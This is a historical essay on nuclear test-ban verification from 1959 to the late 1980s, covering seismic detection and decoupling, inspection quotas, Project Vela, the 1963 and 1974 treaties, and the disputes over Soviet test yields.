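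In early 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, raised a more serious problem. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes and cracks the rock around it, which sends out strong seismic waves. Latter calculated that if the bomb hung in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls would be too low to break the rock. The walls would flex and spring back, and much less energy would travel outwards as waves. He thought this *decoupling* could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300.

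A government panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner judged that a cavity was more likely to muffle an explosion by a factor of about ten than by 300. At a factor of ten, a 20-kiloton explosion would look like one of 2 kilotons, which a good network might detect. At 300, it would look like one of less than 0.07 kilotons, which no network under discussion could have detected. Robert Bacher, a physicist advising the government, estimated that a 10-kiloton test needed a cavity of about a million cubic metres. He put the cost of digging it at only $2 million to $4 million, but an adviser to the Secretary of State thought the engineering difficulties almost insurmountable.

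Small TNT explosions in cavities that year and in 1960 supported the principle, though the factor was below 300. No one had tried it with a nuclear bomb. The Soviet delegates eventually accepted the theory but said nobody had shown it could work in practice, and asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to cheat. The American physicist Hans Bethe presented the idea in Geneva even though he favoured a ban. He later said the Russians seemed stunned, because it implied that Washington thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale.

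In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that a 100-kiloton test might be made to look like a half-kiloton one. About 1,715 natural events a year in the Soviet Union were at least that large, according to the inflated earthquake figures. Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests seemed impossible.

### Policeable tests and magnitude 4.75

Eisenhower had already suggested a way round the problem on 13 April 1959, when he offered to ban only "policeable" tests, those in the oceans and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres. Khrushchev replied that all tests were policeable and that the Americans simply wanted to go on testing underground and in space.

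A month later, however, Khrushchev gave ground on the veto. He suggested that each side have a fixed number of inspections a year, which nobody could block, and said the number need not be large. Until then the West had wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections, which had led to a dispute over the burden of proof. Soviet experts wanted to inspect only events with positive signs of an explosion, while Western experts said no such signs were known and any event not shown to be an earthquake should qualify. A quota avoided that dispute but left the two sides bargaining over the number.

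On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed banning all tests in the air and under water, and underground tests of seismic magnitude 4.75 or more. American experts believed this corresponded to 19 or 20 kilotons, although the conversion later turned out to depend heavily on the local rock. The proposal also called for about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. In March the Soviet government accepted the threshold on condition that nobody tested below it while the two sides did research together, but it did not specify a number of inspections.

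The leaders intended to settle the remaining questions, the number of inspections and the length of the pause, at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed. In July Moscow offered three inspections a year. Around the same time, an American study estimated that building 21 control posts in the Soviet Union would cost between $1 billion and $5 billion. The estimate was that high because the planners had included large airfields and icebreakers, and officials rejected it a few weeks later.

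None of the three powers was testing during this time. Their informal halt lasted almost three years without inspectors, and nobody could be certain that all three were keeping to it. When Kennedy's advisers asked in April 1961 whether the Soviet Union might be testing in secret, the CIA director, Allen Dulles, said that detecting a small test would be a matter of luck.

On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing in the atmosphere, and American acoustic sensors picked up the first explosion almost at once. About 30 more atmospheric tests followed within 60 days, including the largest explosion ever made, at more than 50 megatons. No treaty was in force, but this was breakout in practice. The American laboratories were unprepared, partly because officials had not let them buy cable during the halt, in case Moscow took it as a sign that they were about to test. A panel under Bethe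 concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of their preparation while the halt was still in effect. Sensors can detect a test within hours, but not the months of preparation before it.

### Two numbers that are easy to confuse

In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed two draft treaties. One banned all tests and required inspections but did not specify how many. The other banned tests in the air, in space and under water, and required no inspections. Moscow rejected the full ban because of the inspections and the partial one because it allowed underground tests.

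The Cuban missile crisis in October made both governments more eager to reach an agreement. The Soviet side took up a proposal that American and Soviet scientists had made together at a conference in London. Sealed automatic seismic stations, nicknamed "black boxes", would record tremors on each country's territory without a foreign crew. Washington accepted them in place of staffed control posts but not in place of inspections. From then on the negotiators bargained over both the number of inspection visits allowed each year and the number of black boxes to be kept permanently on Soviet soil.

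| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year in the Soviet Union | 20 in 1960; 12 to 20 in 1961; 8 to 10 in late 1962; finally 7 | 3 in 1960; none from late 1961; 2 or 3 in December 1962; none from July 1963 |
| Automatic stations in the Soviet Union | 8 to 10, or perhaps 7 | 3 |

The American and Soviet positions were close to seven against three on both on-site inspections and unmanned seismic stations, so later accounts often confuse the two. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* reports that the Americans insisted on 8 to 10 stations, while Richards and Zavales write that Washington might have settled for seven.

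Khrushchev believed he had already met the American terms. He told Kennedy in December 1962 that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had said two to four inspections would be enough. Dean denied it, and the interpreter supported Dean. In January 1963 Kennedy privately authorised his chief arms control official, William Foster, to settle for five, but the Soviet negotiators would not discuss more than three. By March Khrushchev was telling the British ambassador that he would not add even one more.

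A rough calculation shows how much the difference mattered. By 1962 new research had cut the American estimate of unidentified seismic events above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union to between 10 and 15 a year. The calculation assumes that one of 15 such events is a secret test, that inspectors pick events at random, and that they always find the evidence when they visit the right place.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching the test |
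|---|---|
| 3 | 20 per cent |
| 5 | 33 per cent |
| 7 | 47 per cent |
| 10 | 67 per cent |

If a 30 per cent risk of exposure would deter a cheat, as SIPRI suggested, five inspections would have been enough, but not three. A state that needed several tests would have faced a higher risk of exposure each year. But below magnitude 4.75, inspectors would have had many more seismic events to choose from and might well have found nothing. Harold Brown, who advised the American delegation as a young physicist, wrote in 1959 that an inspection had only a very small chance of success.

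Even if the two sides had agreed on five inspections, they would still have had to agree on how large an area each team could search, who would serve on the teams and which events would qualify. According to the National Academies' history, it is hard to judge whether they could have done so. The Americans would have had to simplify their very elaborate procedures, and the Soviet government would have had to allow much more access than it had ever offered.

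### What the treaty bans

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and said he would accept a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, arrived in Moscow in mid-July with instructions to try for a full ban and settle for a partial one. Khrushchev would not discuss inspectors, and the negotiators finished the partial treaty in ten days. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on 5 August. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October.

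Each party promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in those three environments. The second phrase covers peaceful explosions, such as those for digging canals, because nobody could tell them apart from weapon tests without extra controls. The treaty also bans an explosion anywhere else if it spreads radioactive debris outside the country's own territory. *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in Retrospect* (Bechhoefer, 1973) explains that without this clause a state could have put a bomb a few feet down, covered it with a shovelful of dirt and called the test underground. Large countries can comply more easily, since debris from the middle of Siberia is less likely to reach a border than debris from Panama.

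The treaty has no article on verification. It sets up no control posts, no commission and no inspections, and relies entirely on the instruments each government already had. A party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that events related to the treaty have put its supreme interests at risk.

### Whether detection decided the outcome

The main evidence that detection mattered is that the ban matched what the three governments could monitor from outside. Both sides accepted that they could monitor the air, space and the sea with their own instruments. The Americans thought they needed inspectors to monitor underground tests, the Soviet government refused to admit any, and those tests stayed legal unless they spread radioactive debris across borders. That exception fits the same pattern, because foreign aircraft could collect the debris.

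The treaty's limits do not perfectly match what could be verified, however. It bans tests in outer space and in inland waters, although a 1962 panel under Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, had found that these would be hard to detect. Fallout could also explain the choice of environments, since the treaty banned the tests that spread it, and fallout was what the public most wanted to stop. A partial ban would have applied to much the same environments even if nobody had cared about verification.

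Detection also cannot explain why the ban came in 1963. The West offered versions of it in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Moscow turned it down each time. The air-sampling planes of 1959 were already capable enough to monitor the ban agreed in 1963. Burr and Montford point instead to the fear caused by the Cuban missile crisis, a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June 1963 and the growing quarrel between Moscow and Beijing. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, which was preparing its first bomb and would refuse to sign.

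The Soviet refusal of inspectors came from Khrushchev's fear of spies and also had little to do with seismology. He had some reason for this fear. Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union, and in late 1962 the KGB caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who had been passing military secrets to the West. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Better seismometers could still have helped by making inspectors unnecessary. From November 1961 until it briefly revived its offer of an inspection quota in December 1962, Moscow was offering a ban that relied on national instruments alone. The Americans rejected that offer partly because of estimates that later proved much too pessimistic.

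But many American opponents of a full ban would have opposed it even with perfect instruments. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States could keep its nuclear lead "only through an energetic test program in all environments". The weapons laboratories also wanted to go on testing. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and Kennedy wanted more than the minimum. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had the same information about monitoring as the Chiefs but concluded that the country would run greater risks without a ban than with one. They disagreed about the value of the tests, which better seismology could not settle.

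Doubts about detection therefore explain why the treaty left out underground tests better than they explain why it came in 1963. They also gave supporters of continued testing a technical-sounding argument. Better seismology in 1962 would have improved the chances of a full ban, but it would still have had to get past the Joint Chiefs and the Senate.

Kennedy won the Joint Chiefs' support for the partial ban by promising to run an extensive underground test programme, keep the laboratories strong, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests and improve monitoring of other countries. The United States never resumed atmospheric tests, but keeping ships, aircraft and staff ready for them had cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion by 1993.

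The three signatories stopped testing in the air. France, which did not sign, continued until the mid-1970s, and China, which also did not sign, until 1980. Even so, by 1970 the fallout of strontium-90, a long-lived radioactive substance, had dropped to 5 per cent of its 1963 level. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 tests underground, about one a week, and Richards and Zavales found no sign that the treaty had held back the superpowers' development of new weapons.

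## Project Vela: paying for detection research on purpose

The United States settled for a partial test ban in 1963 partly because its officials doubted that they could identify underground tests from abroad. By then the Defense Department had spent four years funding research to remove that doubt, under the name Project Vela. DARPA, the agency that ran the programme, took on the job on 2 September 1959, when negotiators in Geneva were still trying to ban all tests. Accounts of Vela often get this order wrong and present it as a way of monitoring the 1963 treaty. DARPA's *Vela*, an entry in the agency's online timeline, makes this mistake and also puts the first satellite launch three days after the signing, when it was ten weeks after.

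### Two panels and a new agency

The Berkner panel, which judged in March 1959 that a cavity would muffle a bomb less than some feared, also drew up a plan for better seismology. It wanted 100 seismometers at each control post, instead of the ten or so the Geneva experts had proposed. In earthquake regions it wanted unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart, which it expected to identify 98 per cent of one-kiloton events. It also proposed modern instruments for 100 to 200 existing earthquake stations around the world, seismometers in deep boreholes, and a series of test explosions. A second panel, under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, studied explosions at high altitude and in space and concluded that satellites could detect them.

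In April 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and the deputy secretary of defense agreed that the Defense Department should run the research. The commission was a poor candidate because some of its leaders bitterly opposed any limit on testing. The Air Force had the experts, wrote most of the first plans for underground detection and expected to control the work. But its monitoring was secret, and the White House wanted research it could publish and show to the Soviet side.

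The job went to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later renamed DARPA), which the Defense Department had created in February 1958 after the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite. ARPA had about seventy professional staff and no laboratories, so it paid the Air Force, other government offices, universities and companies to do the work. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) lists Vela's aims as detecting smaller explosions, finding reliable ways to identify them, and developing techniques for on-site inspection.

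Vela had three parts. Vela Uniform dealt with underground explosions. Vela Sierra looked for explosions at high altitude with instruments on the ground, and Vela Hotel did so with satellites.

### From $0.7 million to $66 million

Before 1960 American seismology received about $0.7 million a year in national support. The Berkner panel outlined a budget of about $18 million a year, plus $12 million in each of two years for test explosions. *Vela Uniform* (Bates, 1961) reported that the underground programme had started at $10 million in its first fiscal year and was now spending at a rate of $66 million a year, making it the country's largest project in the earth sciences. That rate probably overstates total spending for the year, since ARPA had added only about $40 million for Vela to that year's budget.

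In the following years ARPA asked Congress for these sums for all three parts of Vela:

| Fiscal year | Vela, $ million | All of ARPA, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 37 | 186 |
| 1963 | 63 | 257 |
| 1964 | 52 | 280 |
| 1965 | 61 | 283 |
| 1966 | 59 | 277 |

Vela therefore received about a fifth of the agency's budget, second only to missile defence. According to the National Research Council, the government spent $202 million on Vela's seismology before 1970, an amount that would have taken almost 290 years to spend at the old rate. ARPA's seismic budget then fell from $31 million in 1970 to $9 million in 1975.

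### Stations, arrays and boreholes

In the 1950s seismologists kept their records on paper, and few people outside their institutions saw them. Stations used different instruments, so a wave could look large at one station and small at another only because the instruments differed. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey used Vela money to build the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network, which grew to about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States. Every station recorded continuously, with the same instruments and in the same format.

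The network was useful almost immediately. On 11 October 1961, six of the new stations and a station in Sweden recorded the Soviet Union's first underground nuclear test. In February 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission announced another Soviet underground test on the day it happened, and in May several stations detected a French test in the Algerian desert. The two 1962 tests were large, at roughly 30 to 50 kilotons. The 1961 test had a magnitude of only about 4.8, or about 3 kilotons by a formula seismologists later derived for that site. Distant stations could therefore detect a fairly small underground explosion, but three tests were too few to show how small an explosion a government could hide. The stations' records also helped geologists develop the theory that the earth's crust consists of moving plates.

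Seismologists grouped instruments into *arrays* to pick out fainter signals. If ten seismometers near one another record the same weak wave, an analyst can shift the records in time until the wave lines up and then add them together. The wave becomes ten times larger, but the random noise partly cancels and grows only about threefold, so the wave stands out about three times better than on a single record. With 100 seismometers, it would stand out about ten times better.

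ARPA built seven small arrays in the United States to the Geneva experts' design. The first, at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, could detect events of magnitude 4 from more than 2,000 miles away. In 1962 American experts equated that magnitude with a one-kiloton explosion, but they could reliably identify only events of about 5 kilotons or more.

Lowering seismometers into deep boreholes, away from the noise of wind and traffic, made signals stand out five to ten times better. Better earthquake records also corrected American estimates of how many shallow earthquakes the Soviet Union had each year, which had rested on records from just two years, 1932 and 1936. The new data cut the estimate for earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 to about 40, and for those above magnitude 4 from 600 to about 170. Largely for this reason, the United States asked for fewer inspections in 1962.

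### Cowboy, Gnome and Dribble

The Berkner panel had also asked for explosions to study, because seismologists in 1959 had useful records of only three underground nuclear tests. The first series, Project Cowboy, was the chemical explosions in cavities that in 1960 supported Albert Latter's idea of decoupling. Engineers concluded at the same time that a country could already make such cavities by dissolving salt with water.

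The Soviet government objected to the nuclear explosions planned for Vela because the United States could use them to develop weapons. The objection had some basis, because the Pentagon intended to study weapons effects in the same tests. The two sides could not agree on safeguards, and ARPA postponed the nuclear part.

The first nuclear explosion in salt, Gnome, came after the testing halt had collapsed. The Atomic Energy Commission exploded the 3-kiloton device in New Mexico on 10 December 1961. Seismologists had expected, from the Cowboy results, that salt would give a signal about two and a half times weaker than the volcanic rock in Nevada. Instead Gnome's signals were larger than those of Logan, a 5-kiloton test in Nevada, and stations in Japan and Sweden recorded them. This was the first clear sign to American scientists that explosions of quite different yields could produce the same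 magnitude in different places.

Gnome also gave sceptics a good argument, as Richards and Zavales recount. Seismologists working from distant records placed the explosion about 130 kilometres deep, although its real depth was about 350 metres. No one can drill to 130 kilometres, so they would have called it an earthquake. Soviet negotiators had proposed opening 200 square kilometres around the calculated position to inspectors, and the true site lay outside that area. The error arose because seismic waves travel at different speeds through the crust of different regions. Seismologists could correct for this once they had measured the speeds, but nobody had done so for most of the Soviet Union.

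Project Dribble was the proper test of decoupling, a planned series of six explosions, some packed tightly in salt and some in cavities. ARPA ran out of money and stopped work, then restarted in September 1962 with a plan to spend a year and $3.2 million on a cavity for a 100-ton bomb. By 1965 the project had spent more than that without starting to dig. The team instead used a cavity that a 5.3-kiloton explosion called Salmon had made in a Mississippi salt dome in October 1964. In December 1966 they set off a 0.38-kiloton bomb, Sterling, inside it. The signal was about 70 times weaker than a tightly packed bomb of that size would have produced.

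So decoupling was real, and the true factor lay between the Berkner panel's ten and Latter's 300. At a factor of 70, a 20-kiloton test would look like one of about 0.3 kilotons. But Sterling used a very small bomb, and a larger one would need a proportionally larger cavity. Making the cavity with a nuclear explosion, as the Americans had done, would also give the site away. Dribble's delays suggest that such a test was hard even for a government that did not have to hide it.

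Vela's scientists also found that a bomb exploded in loose, dry soil, called alluvium, gives a signal only a seventh as strong as the same bomb would in Nevada's volcanic rock. Hiding a test in alluvium would cost less than hiding it in a cavity, but the ground above would probably collapse and leave a visible crater.

### Comparing surface waves with body waves

These experiments improved detection more than identification. The method that finally distinguished bombs from earthquakes compared two kinds of wave. The *P-wave*, which arrives first, is a *body wave*, meaning that it travels through the earth's deep interior. It moves as a pulse of compression, much as sound travels through air. *Surface waves* spread along the ground, arrive later and vibrate much more slowly, about once every 20 seconds compared with roughly once a second for the P-wave.

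An underground explosion acts on a small region of rock for a fraction of a second, which makes a strong P-wave but only weak surface waves. The slip in an earthquake covers a larger area and lasts longer, so it sets off much larger surface waves. The test works like this:

1. Measure the P-wave at distant stations and convert its size into a *body-wave magnitude*.
2. Measure the surface waves from the same event and convert their size into a *surface-wave magnitude*.
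3. Look up the surface-wave magnitude that a shallow earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude would normally have.
4. If the measured figure is far below it, the event was an explosion.

Longshot, an American nuclear test in the Aleutian Islands in 1965, had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9. An earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude should have had a surface-wave magnitude of about 6.1. Each whole unit of magnitude means waves ten times larger, so Longshot's surface waves were about 160 times smaller than expected from an earthquake. Two seismologists then used the same comparison to correctly identify two events in southern Algeria as nuclear explosions.

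The separation is not always so clear. In Nevada the average gap was 0.8 of a magnitude unit, or a factor of about six. But a study finished in 1971 found that earthquakes and explosions stayed apart even below magnitude 4. In practice, though, the surface waves of a small explosion are often too faint to measure from far away. The test also works only for shallow events, but this matters little because a deep event cannot be a bomb. Lynn Sykes and colleagues later found that 90 per cent of events above magnitude 4.5 could be identified as earthquakes by location alone, because they happened more than 30 kilometres down or more than 25 kilometres out to sea. The surface-wave test identified all the rest.

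Specialists in quarry blasts had known for years before 1963 that explosions and earthquakes produce different mixtures of waves. But quarry blasts are usually too small to record at long range, and the test-ban negotiators and their advisers focused almost entirely on the first movement of the P-wave. On 1 June 1963, a group at Columbia University's Lamont observatory published the key comparison, covering more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions. Most of the earthquakes made surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from any explosion of similar strength. Harriman arrived in Moscow six weeks later. The one seismologist in the American delegation, Frank Press, asked to meet his Soviet counterparts, but Soviet officials said they were all away.

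### How the 1959 estimate went wrong

Carl Romney's 1959 estimate of 100 to 500 ambiguous earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China, where the true figure was about zero, combined answers to three separate questions. All three erred in the same direction:

| | Romney, 1959 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes a year worldwide, magnitude 4 and above | 20,000 | about 7,500 |
| Smallest events that a dense global network could reliably detect | magnitude 4 to 4.5 | magnitude 3 to 3.5 |
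| Yield that gives magnitude 4.75 | 19 kilotons | 10 kilotons in Nevada, 2.5 at the main Soviet site |

The third error made the other two worse. Romney appears to have converted yield (Y, in kilotons) into magnitude (m) with a formula based on Nevada:

m = 3.9 + 0.67 log Y

For 5 kilotons this gives a magnitude of about 4.4. The formula that seismologists later worked out for the Soviet site in Kazakhstan was

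m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

which gives about 5.0. A 5-kiloton Soviet test would therefore send out waves about four times larger than Romney assumed. Earthquakes also become roughly ten times rarer with each whole step in magnitude, so there would be only about a quarter as many of them to confuse with the bomb. The few that remained would then have had to pass the surface-wave test, which Romney did not have.

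He could not have known the Soviet formula in 1959, because the Soviet Union had not yet tested underground. A hint came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan, and reported waves as strong as those from a 5-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. Albert Latter refused to accept the report because the Soviet side had not given any confirming details. Richards and Zavales conclude that it was about right.

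### The satellites and the flash of 1979

Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, thought the Vela satellites would be expensive and that nobody would really test behind the moon. Because rockets of the time often failed, early plans allowed for nine launches, at a cost of $104 million, just to find out whether the idea worked.

The first pair of satellites went up on 16 October 1963, six days after the treaty came into force. *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (2023), published in Sandia Lab News by the weapons laboratory that built part of the electronics, reports that the two satellites took up positions about 60,000 miles out, on opposite sides of the earth. Each carried detectors for X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons, which a nuclear explosion in space sends out in all directions. The first launch achieved everything ARPA had planned for five launches,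 and the satellites lasted far longer than expected. The satellite programme had cost about $155 million when the Air Force took it over in 1970.

These first satellites looked for explosions in space and could not see deep into the atmosphere, though according to DARPA they carried optical sensors for that purpose. Sandia Lab News dates that ability to the fourth pair, launched in April 1967, which faced the earth and carried light detectors. The United States had accepted a ban on tests in space before it had any satellite that could check it. Robert Sproull, who took over ARPA in 1963, later argued that the Joint Chiefs of Staff would not have supported the treaty without Vela, because the agency could tell them credibly what its instruments would soon be able to do. Sproull was defending the agency's record, but the Chiefs had made better monitoring a condition of their support.

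On 22 September 1979, a Vela satellite launched ten years earlier recorded a double flash from the South Atlantic or southern Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the air produces a double flash because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball and then lets its light through again. Vela satellites had already recorded many French and Chinese tests this way. But this time the readings from the satellite's two light detectors differed in a way they had not for known explosions, and aircraft sent to collect radioactive debris found none.

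President Carter's science adviser appointed a panel under Jack Ruina, who had run ARPA in the early 1960s. The panel concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not a nuclear explosion and might have been sunlight reflected from fragments after a tiny meteoroid hit the satellite. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Naval Research Laboratory thought it was a nuclear test of a few kilotons. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa, both of which had joined the 1963 treaty. Neither has admitted to a test, and the question remains open.

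Identification failed here because one sensor had detected something that no other instrument clearly confirmed. The Soviet test of 1949, by contrast, had left radioactive debris that could be confirmed from hundreds of samples. The treaty also had no inspectors and offered no way to pursue the matter.

### Good enough, and no full ban

Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s, about ten years after Rainier, the first contained underground test, American monitoring was as good as Washington had wanted in 1963, although the standard stations would have needed reinforcement in Europe and Asia. Vela must have shortened the wait, since the old budget could not have paid for even a small part of the network. But much of the progress came after 1963, when regular underground testing gave seismologists real explosions to study. A treaty might have produced better monitoring than research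 alone did. The 170 control posts that the experts proposed in 1958 were never built, but Richards and Zavales estimate that they would have detected events down to about magnitude 3, ten times better than the United States was asking for.

ARPA tried once more to solve the detection problem with a single large instrument, a Montana array designed for about 500 seismometers spread over a wide area. President Johnson dedicated it in October 1965, and its supporters hoped that a worldwide set of such arrays would make inspections on Soviet soil unnecessary. McNamara ordered planning for the worldwide network before the Montana array had produced results. In late 1966 an outside review found that the array fell short of its designers' predictions and that a network of smaller stations would do as well or better for much less money. The cheaper network might have supported a test ban, but nobody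 built either network. By then the White House had lost interest, and the Pentagon wanted more underground tests to develop small warheads for new missiles.

The agency's position inside the Defense Department then became a problem. In July 1970 ARPA held a conference of seismologists at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, and one of its programme managers, who favoured a ban, wrote an optimistic summary. The *Washington Post* exaggerated it, reporting that scientists could now identify even the smallest tests. ARPA withdrew the summary and issued a more cautious one. Three seismologists who had read both said the original described their views better, and Senator Clifford Case accused the agency of suppressing the findings.

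Case proposed moving Vela to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, arguing that the department that wanted to keep testing should not control research into how to stop it. His suspicion had some basis, since ARPA gave much more attention to ways of hiding a test, such as setting it off in alluvium, than to the evidence that the Soviet Union had little alluvium deep enough to use. But the disarmament agency did not want the programme, which would have roughly doubled its budget, and said that ARPA already gave it the data. The Senate rejected the move by 45 votes to 33 in May 1972, after the Pentagon promised to continue the research, which ARPA had been planning to end by 1974.

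## Yield limits and the comprehensive test ban

Two years after the Senate left Vela with the Pentagon, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed to limit the size of the underground tests that the 1963 treaty had allowed. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in Moscow on 3 July 1974, capped each test at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they were keeping to the limit, but the treaty entered into force only in 1990, after a long American argument over whether anyone could measure a Soviet explosion accurately enough to verify it.

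### How the limit came to be 150 kilotons

Seismologists had little influence on the yield limit. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Overnight, Secretary of State Kissinger learned that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150, and Kissinger raised the American offer before the Soviet side had replied. Stations outside the Soviet Union could easily have monitored any of the three limits, but the highest interfered least with American weapons development. A cap also removed a possible Soviet advantage in very large tests, which damaged buildings in Las Vegas when the United States held them in Nevada, whereas the Soviet Union was thought to have set off about 3,000 kilotons on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya.

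The cap did not take effect until the spring of 1976, while negotiators finished a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. In the meantime, American laboratories tested warheads for the next generation of missiles at yields two to seven times the limit, and assumed that the Soviet Union was doing the same. Once those tests were done, a modest error in measuring later ones seemed to matter less.

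### Turning ground motion into kilotons

Stations all over the world pick up a 150-kiloton explosion, and analysts have no trouble identifying it as a bomb. A cap on yield also requires them to say how big the bomb was, which takes two steps. First they measure the P-wave and calculate a magnitude:

m = log(A/T) + C

Here A is the size of the ground's movement in nanometres, T is the length of one cycle in seconds, and C corrects for the distance to the station. Averaging over many stations gives a reliable figure.

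The second step, from magnitude to yield, is much less secure. Seismologists need past explosions of known yield, and in the 1970s the Americans had these mainly from their own tests. For explosions in wet tuff, the water-soaked volcanic rock under the Nevada site, they later settled on

m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

where Y is the yield in kilotons. At the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, the formula is the one that showed how far off Romney's 1959 conversion was:

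m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

The two differ because the upper mantle under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the wave, while the older, cooler rock under Kazakhstan passes it on. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons therefore produces a magnitude of

4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.08

An analyst who put 6.08 into the Nevada formula would get

log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.67, so Y ≈ 470 kilotons

| True yield of a Soviet test | Magnitude | Yield by the Nevada formula |
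|---|---|---|
| 50 kilotons | 5.72 | 170 kilotons |
| 100 kilotons | 5.95 | 320 kilotons |
| 150 kilotons | 6.08 | 470 kilotons |

This method would have made any Soviet test above about 44 kilotons look like a violation. American scientists had known of the problem since the mid-1960s. Longshot, the 1965 test in Alaska, had an announced yield of 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula used at the time gave an estimate of 300.

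### Half a correction

When the cap took effect, the Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well over 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's own scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for the difference between the sites, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be sure of never underestimating a Soviet explosion.

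Washington kept its own constants secret, but the published formulas give an idea of the effect. At 150 kilotons the two sites differ by 0.40 of a magnitude unit. Subtracting only 0.20 to correct for this makes a legal 150-kiloton test look like one of about 265 kilotons. Because the Soviet Union was testing close to the limit, the caution that protected the United States from missing a violation also made false accusations almost certain.

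From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Supporters of the charge estimated the largest Soviet tests at 260 to 800 kilotons. The Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection* reports that the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes concluded that the seven largest tests from 1976 to 1982 were all nearly the same size, close to 150 kilotons. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) attributes the accusations to a failure to allow properly for geology.

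The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* made the accusers' case. It portrayed the 1977 correction as a way to avoid confronting Moscow. It also pointed out that analysts can compare explosions at the same site very accurately, and that most of the suspicious ones came from one area, Shagan River in Kazakhstan. But these comparisons show only the tests' relative sizes. If the largest tests cluster at the same magnitude, the simplest explanation is that Soviet engineers were testing up to a limit, and the Soviet Union had signed a limit of 150 kilotons.

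*Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, went further and claimed that the charges were known to be false when officials first made them. That is harder to show, because scientists deliberately chose the half correction and gave a reason for it, and a later official could have relied on their numbers in good faith.

### What "a factor of two" means

American officials described their yield estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore be as large as 300, and that the Soviet Union could carry out such tests at least occasionally.

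The figures do not support this. A 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or below, and the same chance of being measured at 600 or above. A government planning to cheat could not choose the direction of the error, and if it cheated several times, the errors would tend to average out.

Analysts could also have reduced the error by using several kinds of wave. If each of Z independent methods is accurate to within a factor K, the combined factor F is

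F = K^(1/√Z)

With K equal to 2, combining two methods gives an uncertainty factor of 1.6, and combining three gives 1.5. The additional seismic waves either travel well only across continents or can be measured only when the signal is strong, so they were best recorded at stations inside the Soviet Union.

The treaty included a way to correct the rest of the error. On ratification, each government would give the other the yields of two past tests at each geologically distinct site, which the other could use to calibrate its formula. The United States did not ratify, so the exchange did not take place until June 1988. By then, doubts about Soviet yields had become a main argument against ratifying.

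### Stations in Kazakhstan and cables in Nevada

The Soviet government refused inspectors in the early 1960s, but in 1986 foreign seismologists gained access to its main test site, in Kazakhstan, through a private American environmental group. The group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that May, during a Soviet pause in testing that had begun the previous August. The two organizations installed three temporary seismic stations with American instruments around the site.

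In 1987 members of Congress proposed twelve more stations under the US Geological Survey. The Reagan White House rejected the idea while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. In 1988 a group of American universities made its own arrangement with the Academy and planned about 20 stations.

President Reagan preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how fast it shortens. From that speed and the properties of the rock, analysts calculate the yield. The administration expected accuracy within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar rock. But for a test of around 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the calculated yield by about 50 kilotons.

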